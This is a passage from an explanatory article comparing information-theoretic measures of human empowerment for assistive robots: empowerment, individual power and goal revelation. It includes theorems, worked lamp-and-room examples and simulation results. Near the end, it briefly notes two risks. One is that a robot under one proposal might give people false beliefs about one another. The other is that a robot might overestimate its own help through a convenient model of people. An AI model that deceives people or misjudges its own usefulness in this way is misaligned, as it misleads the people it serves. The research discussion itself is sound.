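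The definition counts any drop as harm, however small. If Yang and colleagues applied it directly to their estimates, estimation error alone would make a robot that affected the bystander no differently from a random one count as harmful in about half of the layouts. The rates near 50% are therefore hard to interpret. The contrast between 27% and 96% is much clearer, because both robots were tested in the same layouts.

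A robot can also maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a separate set of 106 layouts where helping the user had disempowered the bystander, maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the reward the user collected. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and with many bystanders the robot must also know what actions each of them can take.

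### Three measures of what a person can do

We cannot tell from either person's empowerment whether that person can get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares empowerment with two measures that use a list of N possible goals. The person pursues one of these goals for a fixed number of steps, and the robot does not know which.

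**Empowerment** is the closed-loop version here, with the whole sequence of states as the outcome. Goals play no part in it.

**Individual power** comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach g if they tried, with less credit for late arrival. Individual power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals

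Someone who can reliably reach any of k goals has log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham require ζ, the exponent on each goal's probability of success, to be greater than 1 so that reliable goals count for more, and they suggest 2. With ζ = 2, two goals that are certain to succeed give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give 0 bits.

**Goal revelation** is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states, usually assuming all goals are equally likely. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. It is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal is.

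The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The floor B depends only on individual power and the number of goals. Writing P for individual power with P ≥ 0, and c for 2^P/N, the floor is

B = cP + (1 − c) log₂((N − 2^P)/(N − 1))

with the second term equal to zero when c is 1.

The proof of the first inequality uses an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they reached. This guess is right with probability at least c, and Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. The second inequality holds because the goal can influence events only through the person's actions. The last holds because empowerment is a maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the person's actual one. The floor also requires that all goals are equally likely and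 that no sequence of states satisfies two of them.

Individual power can exceed empowerment. The light switch that works 90% of the time gives its user 0.53 bits of empowerment. Whether the user wants the lamp on or off, they succeed 90% of the time, so with ζ = 1 their individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. The floor B and the goal revelation are both 0.53 bits.

Goal revelation does not measure success, as the switch that shows a red light when it fails illustrates. Its goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Like any mutual information, this stays the same if someone crosses the wires, although a user who keeps pressing "on" to get light then never succeeds. Goal sensitivity, the measure for skills that compares success under the right command with success under a random one, would show the difference. If the user does not adapt, individual power falls to minus infinity, the logarithm of zero,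 and the floor falls to 0. A user who learned to press the other way would succeed 90% of the time again.

### Seven lamps and four rooms

The paper's other example shows how much empowerment can differ from usefulness. A person in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven lamps wants to enter one particular room and has three steps. The robot can either connect the lamp board and keep the doors locked, or unlock the doors and disconnect the board.

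| | Lamps work, doors locked | Doors open, lamps dead |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sequences of states | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the chosen room | 0% | 100% |
| Individual power | minus infinity | 2 bits |

With the board, the person can switch any of seven lamps or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences. With the doors open, they can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never, which gives 13. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore connects the lamps and leaves the person locked out of every room. Adding lamps strengthens this preference without limit. The robot makes the same choice if only the final state counts, because the board offers 64 lamp patterns, or 6 bits, and the open doors offer five positions, or 2.32 bits.

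A person can even reach every goal without any influence. If a robot carries a passenger through all four rooms whatever the passenger does, the passenger's empowerment is zero. But Heitzig and Potham's definition counts a goal as reached when the passenger enters the room, so the passenger's individual power for these four goals is close to 2 bits if delays barely matter. The theorem excludes this case by counting only the first room the person enters.

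Such conflicts need not be typical. The paper also simulates 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states in which a person has eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome is a goal, so no influence is wasted on irrelevant outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 58% of the environments, compared with 2% expected from guessing. In an environment without irrelevant lamps or crossed wires, empowerment is a fair guide to goal revelation, but an unreliable way to find the single best state.

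### What each measure needs to know

| Measure | What it requires | What it does without |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | How states follow from the person's actions, given the robot's policy | Goals and a model of the person |
| Effective empowerment | Recordings of the person's actions and later states | Goals and a model of the environment |
| Goal revelation | A list of goals, their probabilities, and what happens when the person pursues each | Whether the person succeeds |
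| Individual power | A list of goals, how the person would pursue each, and how the environment responds | Which goal the person actually has |

Individual power therefore doesn't require guessing what someone currently wants, but it does need a list of things they might want, and the list can decide the result. Suppose we add to the list the 63 new lamp patterns that the person can produce in three steps. The lamp board then gives log₂ 63, or 5.98 bits, of individual power, and a robot that maximises this measure also chooses the lamps. We can make empowerment favour the open doors by restricting the outcome to the person's location. The lamp board then scores zero and the open doors keep their 3.70 bits. Both the original list and this restriction depend on someone's judgement that rooms matter and lamps don't.

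This limits the advantage of a goal-free measure but does not remove it. A designer who chooses locations as the outcome does not have to list destinations or model how a person would try to reach each one. Such a model is hard to check because it must predict how people would pursue goals they may never have. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of people and overestimate how much it helps them.

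Individual power can take human mistakes into account. Suppose a robot offers a menu of k options and the person picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With ζ = 2, individual power is highest at about e^β − 1 options, or six for β = 2. It falls from about 1.1 bits at six options to −1.1 at 100, where the person nearly always picks the wrong one. Over the same range, the capacity of an error-free choice rises from 2.58 to 6.64 bits, so a robot that maximises this capacity would keep adding options.

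Heitzig and Potham also propose a way to combine several people's power that protects those with the least. Suppose four people have 1 bit each, and one of them falls to zero. With one setting of the formula, no gain for the other three can compensate for that loss. With a simple sum, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, a large enough gain could. So far, Heitzig and Potham have derived the consequences of their proposal only for small theoretical cases. Some are unwelcome. For example, their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals.

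For systems already in use, the goal-revelation paper offers a second floor that needs no model of the person. It uses logs that record which goal each user pursued and which goals each session satisfied. Let p be the share of sessions that satisfied the user's own goal, and q the average share of all listed goals that a session satisfied. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

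With four goals, a 90% success rate and one satisfied goal per session on average, this gives 1.37 bits. The robot that carries its passenger through every room gets zero, since p and q are both 1. But a system that always takes people to a wrong room gets 0.42 bits, because the room they end up in still gives some information about which one they wanted. So an operator has to check that p is greater than q before treating a positive value as a sign that users can reach their goals.
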